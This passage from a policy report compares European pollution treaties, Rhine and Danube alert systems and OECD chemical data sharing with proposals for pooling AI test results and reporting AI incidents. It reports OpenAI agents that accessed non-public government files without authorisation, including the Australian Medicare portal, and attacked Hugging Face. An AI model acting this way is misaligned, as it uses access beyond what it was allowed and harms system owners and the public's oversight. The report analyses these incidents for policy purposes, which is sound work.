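The stations also make it harder for A to cheat. If A reported only 60 units, the model would predict that 18 of them fall on B, for a total of 42 with B's own 24. B's stations would still measure 54. The 12-unit gap would give the experts a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that A had lied, because the model might be wrong or B might have undercounted its own emissions.

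### From equal cuts to different targets

The first protocol to cut emissions, signed in 1985, barely used this kind of information. Countries that joined promised to reduce sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. An equal percentage is easy to understand and looks fair, but in the example a 30% cut would leave 37.8 of the 54 units falling on B, about 50% more than the forests can take. Elsewhere, it could make a country pay for cuts that protect very little.

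Both industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis, according to Jan Nilsson, the Swedish expert who led the work on critical loads. Many scientists doubted the idea at first. Researchers had to choose chemical signs to stand in for biological damage, because an ecosystem has no single obvious breaking point. For lakes they used the water's capacity to neutralise acid, and for forests the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water, because aluminium can poison tree roots. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to use critical loads as the basis for the next round of talks and asked every country to map its own.

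The last part was a model of costs. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, combined the tables and the maps with estimates of what each country would have to pay to cut a tonne. In the example, suppose that A can cut its first 40 units for €1 million each, because its power stations have no filters, but that every further unit costs €5 million. B can cut up to 30 units for €1.5 million each. The two plans below both bring B down to its critical load:

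| | Equal percentage cuts | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| A's cut | 54% | 37% |
| B's cut | 54% | 75% |
| Falls on B | 25 | 25 |
| Cost to A | €109 million | €37 million |
| Cost to B | €32 million | €45 million |
| Total cost | €141 million | €82 million |

The cheapest plan saves €59 million, but B has to pay more and make twice the percentage cut, even though most of the sulphur falling on it comes from A. The model can calculate the lowest total cost, but it can't determine whether the plan is fair. The countries still had to bargain over that, though they had much better information.

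The sulphur protocol of 1994 set a different ceiling for each country on this basis. Full protection was not feasible, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulphur deposited in 1990 and the critical loads. For B that would mean removing 17.4 of the 29 excess units. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Britain agreed to cut its by 50%. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the method to several pollutants and several kinds of damage at once.

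Industry has often attacked the models. Grennfelt and colleagues credit IIASA with letting countries and companies check the data behind its results. They also think it mattered that governments collected the data themselves, because each country built up its own experts. A negotiator is more likely to trust a European map if a colleague at home supplied some of the data.

The arguments continue in the current revision of the Gothenburg Protocol. The convention's modelling task force met in April 2026 and compared IIASA's projections with those of several countries (TFIAM's *Chairs report as of 18th of May* (2026)). The Netherlands expects its livestock numbers, and therefore its ammonia emissions, to fall, but IIASA's model doesn't include that decline. The model does include particles that form as hot exhaust gases cool, which Germany leaves out. Both differences change how hard a target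 looks to meet, though neither is a measurement error.

The preliminary results suggest that the countries could halve deaths linked to fine particles and that the benefits would exceed the costs in every scenario. The modellers also tried several ways of narrowing the gap in extra costs between western Europe and countries further east, to encourage more of them to ratify, but found little support among decision-makers. Governments had agreed in December 2025 on frameworks for halving the harm to health and ecosystems by 2040. The campaign group AirClim warns in *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* that assuming a constant population could weaken the target. The task force expects negotiations to last until 2028.

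### How much the treaty caused

European air is far cleaner than it was. The table compares the EU's emissions in 2024 with those in 2005, using figures from the European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990‑2024* (2026). The last column shows the cut the EU promised under the Gothenburg Protocol for 2020 and every year after.

| Pollutant | Fall, 2005 to 2024 | Promised fall |
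|---|---|---|
| Sulphur oxides | 86% | 59% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 54% | 40% |
| Fine particles | 42% | 22% |
| Volatile organic compounds (without methane) | 37% | 28% |
| Ammonia | 18% | 6% |

The promises date from 2012, when the EU had a slightly different membership, so the comparison isn't exact. Ammonia, 94% of which comes from farming, has fallen least.

It is harder to say whether the treaty deserves the credit. The communist countries that signed the 1985 protocol made very slow progress until their heavy industry collapsed around 1990, for reasons unrelated to environmental negotiations. West Germany acted quickly in the 1980s after scientists warned that its own forests were dying. *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China*, which uses Europe and the United States as a comparison, attributes their falling emissions to slower economic growth as well as to policy.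 Byrne finds that the EU passed some of its air pollution laws partly to meet its obligations under the convention, but that EU policy became the main force inside Europe after 1992.

Good compliance doesn't settle the question, because a country complies easily with a promise to do what it was going to do anyway. The size of the overshoot for sulphur in the table gives some support to this suspicion. Two researchers, Helm and Sprinz, tried in 2000 to put a number on the treaty's effect. They compared the actual result with an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty and with the best possible result:

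score = (actual − without treaty) / (best possible − without treaty)

Suppose that a country cut its emissions by 60% under a treaty, would have cut them by 40% without it, and could at best have cut them by 80%. The score is 20 / 40 = 0.5, so the treaty achieved half of what it could have. If the country would have cut them by 55% without the treaty, the score drops to 5 / 25 = 0.2. Nobody can observe how much the country would have cut without the treaty, and Byrne notes that other scholars have widely criticised the method.

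Byrne concludes that the treaty has, on the whole, helped states to agree on contentious issues and reduce pollution. There is a stronger case that EMEP influenced the agreements than that the agreements reduced pollution. The targets of 1994 and 1999 depended on calculations that required shared data, while coal use might have fallen without either set of targets.

### Two panels that review AI evidence

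Nothing like EMEP exists for AI. The nearest counterparts are two groups of experts who read what other people have published.

The International AI Safety Report summarises the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them, but doesn't recommend policies. It began at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations.

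The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader and more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must write an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and the Assembly wanted the first in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

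| | EMEP | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty | Political agreement at a summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Who does the work | National agencies and international centres | Independent experts | 40 appointed experts |
| Raw material | National reports and its own network of stations | Published research, company documents and test results | Existing research |
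| Main product | Data, maps and source tables | Periodic review | Annual summary |
| Does it measure? | Yes | No | No |

A review is useful to a government that can't read thousands of papers, and the UN panel gives countries outside the Network a say in what the world's governments read. But neither panel can order a test or demand an unpublished log. If a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and an outside institute reports 80%, the reviewers can quote both figures and discuss why they might differ, but they have no equivalent of B's stations to show which is nearer the truth. Their review is also missing whatever the original testers left out, which *Evaluation Cards* found is usually something a reader would need to repeat the test.

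Another weakness is that an annual review of fast-moving research will always describe models that developers have already replaced. The February 2026 edition, for example, came out four months before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The Network could in principle do the measuring, but its joint exercises have been occasional and have covered a few models at a time.

### What a shared repository of results would need

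A repository that any institute could add to and search would be a sensible first step towards something like EMEP. It would be easy to do badly. Suppose that two models have each attempted 100 tasks, some at an institute with a good harness and some at one with a poor harness:

| | Good harness | Poor harness | All results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68% |
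| Model Y | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 52% |

Model Y scores higher than model X with either harness, but X leads by 16 points in the pooled figures because it ran most of its tasks with the better harness. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A repository that stored only the pooled figures would mislead its users.

Each record would therefore need the result for every task and the details of the model and set-up that the Network's guide already tells evaluators to log. It should also state who ran the test, what access they had, who paid and whether the developer could veto publication.

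*Every Eval Ever* already offers a common format for much of this, which is probably the easier part. EMEP's experience suggests that the repository would also need a small permanent staff to question strange results, since a database that accepts everything soon fills with figures nobody trusts. The Vienna centre's flag would be simple to copy. Staff would ask an institute to explain any new score for an unchanged model file that differed from its old score by more than a set amount.

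Pooling AI test results would also require rules for corrections. Under the Gothenburg Protocol, a country that misses a target because the accepted way of calculating emissions has changed may apply to adjust its figures. Experts review the application, and the country must still report the unadjusted figures. CEIP's *Review of Adjustments 2025* (2025) reports that only Finland made a new application in 2025 that went to review, while five other countries resubmitted earlier ones. AI testers could similarly publish the new score beside the old one when they fix a faulty parser or decide to count cheating as failure.

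Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. In 2009, EMEP's centres ran on about a quarter of what Congress now gives CAISI, before adjusting for inflation. The expensive part is the testing, which institutes would have to pay for anyway. A mandatory scale of contributions like the one from 1984 would still be worth having, because a repository that depends on one government's goodwill could be shut down after a change of minister.

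EMEP's gap-filling suits sulphur because a country's emissions usually change gradually, so last year's figure is a fair guide to this year's. Copying it for AI models would be unwise because a new model can be much better than its predecessor at one thing and no better at another. If nobody has tested whether the new model can help with chemical weapons, the repository should show an empty cell.

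Even a good repository couldn't produce a table like B's. Amounts of sulphur from two countries can be measured and added together, but model capabilities can't be added this way, because two models that each solve half of a set of hacking tasks may solve the same half. The danger also depends on who uses the models and how well the targets defend themselves. Published weights can reach every country at once, so there is no equivalent of the 30% to calculate. Nobody has established a critical load for AI either. A government could use the repository to learn what a model can do, but it would need other evidence, such as records of use and actual harm, to judge how much of the danger reaches its own population.

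### Results that are too hazardous or sensitive to pool

Grennfelt and colleagues count openness among the reasons for EMEP's success. Sulphate readings are safe to publish, but publishing AI test logs could cause the harm the tests are meant to prevent. If the system succeeds at a dangerous task, the log may contain a working cyberattack or correct instructions for making a nerve agent.

Publishing scores can also help attackers. Suppose a public table shows a model refusing 95% of dangerous requests in English and 60% in Telugu. Regulators could see that the safeguards need work, but attackers could also see which language to use. The institute could tell the developer first and publish the figures after the fault is fixed or a deadline passes. Security researchers commonly do this with software flaws, often allowing 90 days.

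Developers have different worries. Results for an unreleased model could reveal a developer's plans to competitors and might move share prices. Raw chains of thought could help a rival train its own model, and a detailed account of the filters could help both rivals and attackers. These are fair reasons to delay or restrict access, but a developer shouldn't be able to hide a bad score on a product that hospitals already use by calling the score confidential.

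A repository could handle most of this with three levels of access:

| Level | Who can see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Scores for released models, settings, uncertainty, sample questions |
| Restricted | Approved institutes | Full transcripts, private test questions, results for unreleased models |
| Held by the tester | Nobody else, except by special agreement | Working exploits, weapons instructions, jailbreaks that still work |

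For the last level, the repository could record that a result exists, who holds it and what general kind of risk it concerns. It could also store a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An inspector with the right clearance could later confirm that the file the tester hands over is the one it registered, without the repository ever holding the dangerous material.

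The restricted level would cause the most argument. An institute in Kenya would want the same transcripts as one in Britain, while a developer or its home government might refuse to share them with either. If access depended only on who already tests frontier models, the countries with the least evidence would continue to have the least. Countries could instead earn access by showing that they can store the material safely, which an outsider can check.

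## Warning other countries when something goes wrong

On 1 November 1986 a fire broke out in a chemical warehouse owned by the Swiss company Sandoz at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. Firefighters put it out, but their water washed more than 20 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Over the next two weeks the spill moved more than 400 kilometres downstream and killed almost every eel in its path. The warehouse was right by the German border, but the agency reports that the two countries exchanged no information, and German officials could do little about the spill.

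The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment is milder in *International monitoring network records environmental transgressions*, but it concedes that alerts to affected places abroad did not work well. The Dutch, much further down the river, had more time. Jackson's news agency report of 10 November, *Dutch attempt to divert Rhine pollution disaster*, described engineers trying to steer a 100-kilometre band of polluted water to the North Sea by the quickest route. Dutch officials had expected it to arrive on 9 November, eight days after the fire. Polluted water takes days to travel downstream, so a prompt warning gives waterworks there time to close their intakes.

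### How the Rhine plan works

In 1987 the ministers of the Rhine countries decided to have an international warning and alarm plan developed and tested under the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR). Seven main alert centres between Basel and Arnhem now operate the plan.

Under ICPR's *Warning and Alarm Plan Rhine* (2016), a reading above the guidance value for a substance is enough to trigger a report, even if nobody has admitted to an accident. The centre in charge sends the first report to every centre downstream as quickly as possible. If nobody knows where the pollution came from, the centre also sends a "search report" upstream. Each centre then alerts the regional and national services in its own country, which keep their existing emergency plans.

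An older French version of the ICPR plan, *Plan d'avertissement et d'alerte Rhin*, lets a centre leave parts of the form blank if the substance is unknown, so that missing facts don't delay the warning. It requires qualified staff to be present throughout an alert and every centre to keep a log with exact times. A later version has sections on alert exercises and a web-based system, with email and smartphones as fallbacks.

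The ministers also commissioned a computer model for use during accidents. The first version was ready in 1988, according to the International Commission for the Hydrology of the Rhine Basin (CHR), which helped develop it. The model combines details of the accident with current water levels and is simple enough to run on a PC at any warning station.

Monitoring stations along the river can check what an upstream country or company reports. The environment agency of the German state of Hesse, HLNUG, describes stations that store water samples. Investigators can later use these samples and a model of how fast the river flows to work out where a discharge entered and who caused it. Some stations also use live water fleas to detect poison, which helps when nobody knows which chemical to look for.

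### The Danube and the cyanide spill

The Danube countries started their Accident Emergency Warning System in April 1997. It sends messages to downstream countries along a fixed route when pollution threatens to cross a border or a hazardous substance exceeds its threshold. Officials enter the time, place, substances, causes, effects and countermeasures in a standard form, and software translates it into the recipient's language, according to ICPDR's *Accident Emergency Warning System*. (ICPDR is the commission that protects the Danube.)

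At 10 p.m. on 30 January 2000, a dam burst at a gold-processing plant at Baia Mare in Romania. About 100,000 cubic metres of waste escaped, carrying an estimated 50 to 100 tons of cyanide along with heavy metals, as reported in edie's *Urgent action needed to prevent another Baia Mare disaster*. The brochure *The Cyanide Spill at Baia Mare, Romania* (2019) gives the dates on which the plume reached places downstream:

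| Place | Date | Days after the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian–Hungarian border | 1 February | 2 |
| Tiszalök, Hungary | 5 February | 6 |
| Szolnok, Hungary | 9 February | 10 |
| Hungarian–Yugoslav border | 11 February | 12 |
| Belgrade | 14 February | 15 |

The last column shows the most warning each place could have had. Officials at the Hungarian border had at most two days, while those in Belgrade had up to two weeks.

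*Danger heading downstream*, an article on the warning system, credits it with timely measures that prevented more extensive damage to people and ecosystems. That may be right, but the claim comes from the system's supporters, and nobody can observe what would have happened without a warning. A warning helps people avoid the effects of a dam failure but does not prevent the failure, and in this case it did not save the fish. *Participation of IAD-experts in the assessment of impacts*, in Danube News, describes a massive fish kill in the Szamos and Tisza rivers, with cyanide peaking at 32.6 milligrams per litre in the Szamos.

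Most of the system's work is less dramatic. It registered 61 accidents between May 1997 and December 2006, 35 of them involving oil. The countries used the same forms and contacts about six times a year, which must have helped keep staff in practice. The Danube commission later added a database of dangerous substances so that officials who receive a warning can look up the substance involved.

### An AI agent on an Australian health portal

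In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal without authorisation. The portal publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

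Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Australian date | What happened | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
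| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

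OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office learned of the incident. The company discovered it only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It then took another four weeks to write to Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Australia accounted for the other nine days of the delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday to a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found it during a daily check at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but the email didn't go there. The agency then rated the incident's impact "low", and nobody told the AI Safety Institute until an adviser to the minister pointed out that people would ask when the institute had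 been informed.

Comparing the case with the river systems shows which parts were missing:

| Part | On the Rhine and Danube | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring stations and accident reports | OpenAI's review of its own records |
| Trigger | Published guidance values | No agreed threshold |
| Contact point | A named alert centre in each country | A public mailbox that staff checked daily |
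| Message | A standard form, which may go out incomplete | An ordinary email, sent after weeks of fact-checking |
| Independent measurement | Stations downstream test the water | The agency searched its logs, but only after the email |

A contact point and a form would be cheap to set up. A first message could identify the model and the system it reached, and give the time, the kind of data involved, whether the activity has stopped, and a contact to call. It should also list what the sender doesn't yet know. Technical details could follow separately over a secure channel, since circulating details of an unfixed vulnerability is dangerous.

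Deciding what should trigger a warning is harder, because nobody has a guidance value for agents. This case, which the government itself called minor, would probably have fallen below a threshold based on damage, but it would have met one based on the type of event, such as an agent entering a system without permission. Using event type would produce more reports of trivial incidents, but the Danube centres manage with dozens of oil spills.

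Speed matters more for AI warnings than for warnings about a river. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the real figure is several times longer, checking a mailbox once a day is too slow.

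### What the Australian inquiries found

An Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had learned to give notice even with partial information. The Rhine centres have long followed this rule. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

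The known extent of the activity grew over those weeks. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared to be normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

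The government's own "rapid review" is harder to judge. The prime minister's department ran it with the AI Safety Institute, several security bodies and Services Australia, which was partly responsible for the failure under review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but published neither the findings nor the report.

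HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. The police told parliament that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court or prosecutor has tested that view.

In the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the victim, by contrast, noticed first. Agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's wider review, which found the Medicare case, followed this breach. Like a search report on the Rhine, a victim's disclosure can prompt somebody upstream to look for the source.

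### The US–China incident channel

Shortly before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a plan for an alert system covering incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for such incidents, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the two texts side by side. The main difference is that the American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text uses "AI".

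The sentence about the channel contains no definition of an incident, no deadline and no named office on either side. A week later the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

Even a simple telephone line between governments could be useful. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents from the US or China getting into the other country's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A trusted official who could call within the hour would help, even if the two countries tested models differently.

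US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would also exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials were due to settle the details of the channel around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

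Trump and Xi's meeting on 19 November produced few results. In its official summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The White House had not released its own summary when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* after the meeting. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not describe them or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

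Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That would be an important commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. At the end of November, the incident channel existed only as an agreement to create one. Press reports of these remarks mention no contact point or definition for the channel, and they give no sign that the promised exchange on testing took place.

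### What developers have to report

Even with a well-designed channel, governments can share only what they know. If an American company doesn't report a runaway agent, the US government has no information to pass on to China or Australia. The same applies to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

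Outsiders catch some incidents. In October, a security team with roots in California reported that AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent were seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing, which it traced to evaluations of other companies' models, but found no deliberate targeting. Governments depend on developers to report incidents that leave no visible trace.

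The legal duties to report are patchy:

| Jurisdiction | Duty at the end of November 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
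| United States (federal) | No general duty on AI developers | None |
| China | Network operators report larger cybersecurity incidents | Hours |
| Australia | No duty; companies decide what to disclose | None |

The Australian entry comes from Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. China's short deadline applies mainly to the operator of the affected network, so a developer wouldn't necessarily have to report what its agent had done to someone else's network.

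The EU and California both define a reportable incident largely by serious harm. The EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. California's law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways. An agent that reads aggregate statistics on a government portal would probably fall outside both. On the Rhine, by contrast, a high pollution reading is enough to trigger a report before any harm has occurred.

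A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had faced California's 15-day limit from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day limit would have cut the delay by 24 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because the deadline runs from discovery. The deadline would never start to run for a company that never reviews its records, so a duty to report incidents needs to be paired with a duty to look for them.

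In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. These records are like the stored water samples on the Rhine, except that the company that may have caused the incident holds them. A law could require developers to keep their agents' logs for a fixed period and let an inspector search them.

Australia may go further than this. Its review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting, within a set time, of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer or user did not intend. Ministers also plan a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and companies that report promptly should get some protection from those penalties. That is sensible, since developers will report less if they expect a fine each time. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory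 reporting. But the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, and the government doesn't plan to introduce legislation until 2027.

Governments can be slow to share bad news too. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, but other agencies with similar portals would have wanted to know about it. By contrast, a Rhine alert centre has to send its first report downstream as soon as it can. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires officials who receive an incident report to warn an affected country elsewhere.

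## Accepting another country's test results

Ghana's health ministry could act today on a British report about the hospital's model, without asking anyone's permission. But it would have to trust that the British testers were competent, and Britain would have no duty to send the full report. Regulators in other industries make this kind of trust routine with a chain of four links:

- a common method, so that both countries know what a result means;
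- accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that a laboratory is competent to carry out given tests;
- regular inspection, to check that the laboratory still deserves its accreditation;
- mutual recognition, an agreement by which each country accepts results from the others' laboratories.

To rely on another country's test results, regulators need both a test method they understand and a laboratory they can trust. They can't easily interpret data from an unfamiliar method, even if the laboratory was careful, and a good method doesn't help if the laboratory invents its results.

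### How chemical regulators share data

In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had fabricated safety studies that regulators relied on. Around the same time, many governments were writing new chemical laws, each with its own testing requirements. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* lists trade barriers and duplicated testing among the reasons OECD countries began to cooperate.

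In 1981 the OECD adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept the data when they assess that chemical.

The Test Guidelines are the common method. For acute toxicity in fish, for example, the laboratory exposes fish to several concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours to find the concentration that kills half of them. Good Laboratory Practice covers how the laboratory runs and records the study. One named person is responsible for each study, a separate quality assurance team checks the work, and the laboratory archives the raw data. An inspector can therefore trace a number in the final report back to the original count of dead fish and the day it was made, but this doesn't prove that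 the study addressed the right question.

Each country has an authority that inspects its laboratories and audits some of their studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically visit that authority, observe its work and report on whether its judgement is reliable. A German regulator can therefore accept fish data from an Indian laboratory that no German has visited.

India isn't a member of the OECD, but non-members have been able to join the system in two steps since 1997. A country first agrees to accept data from the existing participants and sets up its own inspections. The other participants don't have to accept data from the country's laboratories until a visiting team is satisfied with those inspections. According to the OECD, seven non-members now take part alongside its 38 members.

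The countries share data but make their own decisions. A regulator who accepts the Indian study can ask for further tests or ban the chemical anyway, perhaps because local rivers are small and slow. The EU decided in 2004 not to approve the weedkiller atrazine because of groundwater contamination, while American farmers still use it.

### What sharing chemical data saves

*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme produces net savings of about €309 million a year. The OECD surveyed governments and companies in 2018 about how many new products companies launch, how many regions they sell in and what the tests cost. It also estimated what share of the tests a second region would refuse to accept if there were no common rules.

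Pesticides account for most of the total. The calculation assumes 11 new pesticides a year, each needing €21.5 million of tests and sold in an average of 3.5 regions. The tests for the first region are necessary in any case. Without the system, each of the other 2.5 regions would make the company repeat 35% of them:

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

| Source of saving or cost | € million a year |
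|---|---|
| Pesticide tests | 206.9 |
| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants | 61.3 |
| Tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Tests of existing chemicals and shared paperwork | 5.0 |
| Meetings and secretariat | −8.4 |
| **Net saving** | **309.5** |

Nearly two-thirds of the gross saving therefore depends on 11 products a year and a guess about how many tests other regions would refuse without the agreement. If they refused only 20% of the tests instead of 35%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. But its cost estimate covers only the secretariat and the delegates' time and travel, leaving out the national inspectors and whatever laboratories spend on keeping proper records.

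The saving is also 75% higher than in the OECD's previous report, from 2010, but nearly half of the increase comes from biocides, which that report didn't count. The €309 million figure is therefore rough, though the uncounted costs would have to be very large to cancel out the saving. The system also spares about 32,700 animals a year in the testing of new industrial chemicals alone.

AI regulators shouldn't expect savings on this scale from sharing automated question sets, which cost far less than €21.5 million to run. Sharing would save more on uplift studies and on long agent tasks that need human baselines.

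### Certifying countries instead of companies

The OECD system works because foreign teams examine each country's inspectors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, with a stronger sanction. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them, rather than certifying companies or models.

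The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its airlines and airports, but it doesn't license pilots or airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country doesn't meet them. An excellent airline can therefore lose its American routes because its government supervises airlines badly, which gives the airline a reason to press for better supervision.

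To earn a certificate under one version of the plan, a country would have to license the training of models above a certain size, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The suggested threshold was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations during training. Certified countries would ban imports of AI-made goods from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

A country could even be required to pass these trade bans into law before getting its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let somebody else punish a rule-breaker, since the punisher loses trade too. With the bans already in law, a government would have to act to avoid punishing. Such a penalty can end a prisoner's dilemma. Trager and colleagues concede that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

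One objection to the plan is that international inspectors might learn trade secrets from the most advanced laboratories and pass them on. To prevent this, the plan would have only the national regulator inspect those laboratories, while the international body examined the regulator. This works well for inspections but less well for writing standards, because experts may need to know the latest training methods to decide what to test. The organisation could adopt a standard on a government's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons, but other countries would then have less reason to trust the standard.

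The United States and China might also want different rules, or use the organisation to spy on each other. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, or starting with a group of friendly countries. Starting with friendly countries would be quicker, but might leave out the country whose models worry the others most.

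Small countries couldn't afford their own regulator, so the organisation would offer to monitor companies for them. Aviation has a precedent. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The import bans could also conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions for safety and security, but a panel might ask whether a milder measure would be enough. Trager and colleagues think bans that follow an agreed international standard would probably be allowed, as long as they reduce the risk.

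They support the comparison with aviation by pointing out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training must explain much of this, so the figures don't show how much ICAO contributed. Enforcement is also easier in aviation because aeroplanes have to land, whereas customs officers can't tell which model helped to design a product, and anyone can download published weights. The import ban therefore looks like the weakest part of the plan. A certificate without a ban could still help a ministry like Ghana's decide whose test results to trust.

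The United States would currently fail any standard that required licences, because most testing of frontier AI there depends on the developer's consent. Certified countries would then have to ban goods made with American AI, which few of them could afford to do.

### Which links exist for AI

| Link | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | OECD Test Guidelines | A voluntary guide for simple automated tests; ISO/IEC 42119-8 is still a draft |
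| Competent laboratory | Compliance with Good Laboratory Practice | No accreditation designed for frontier evaluators |
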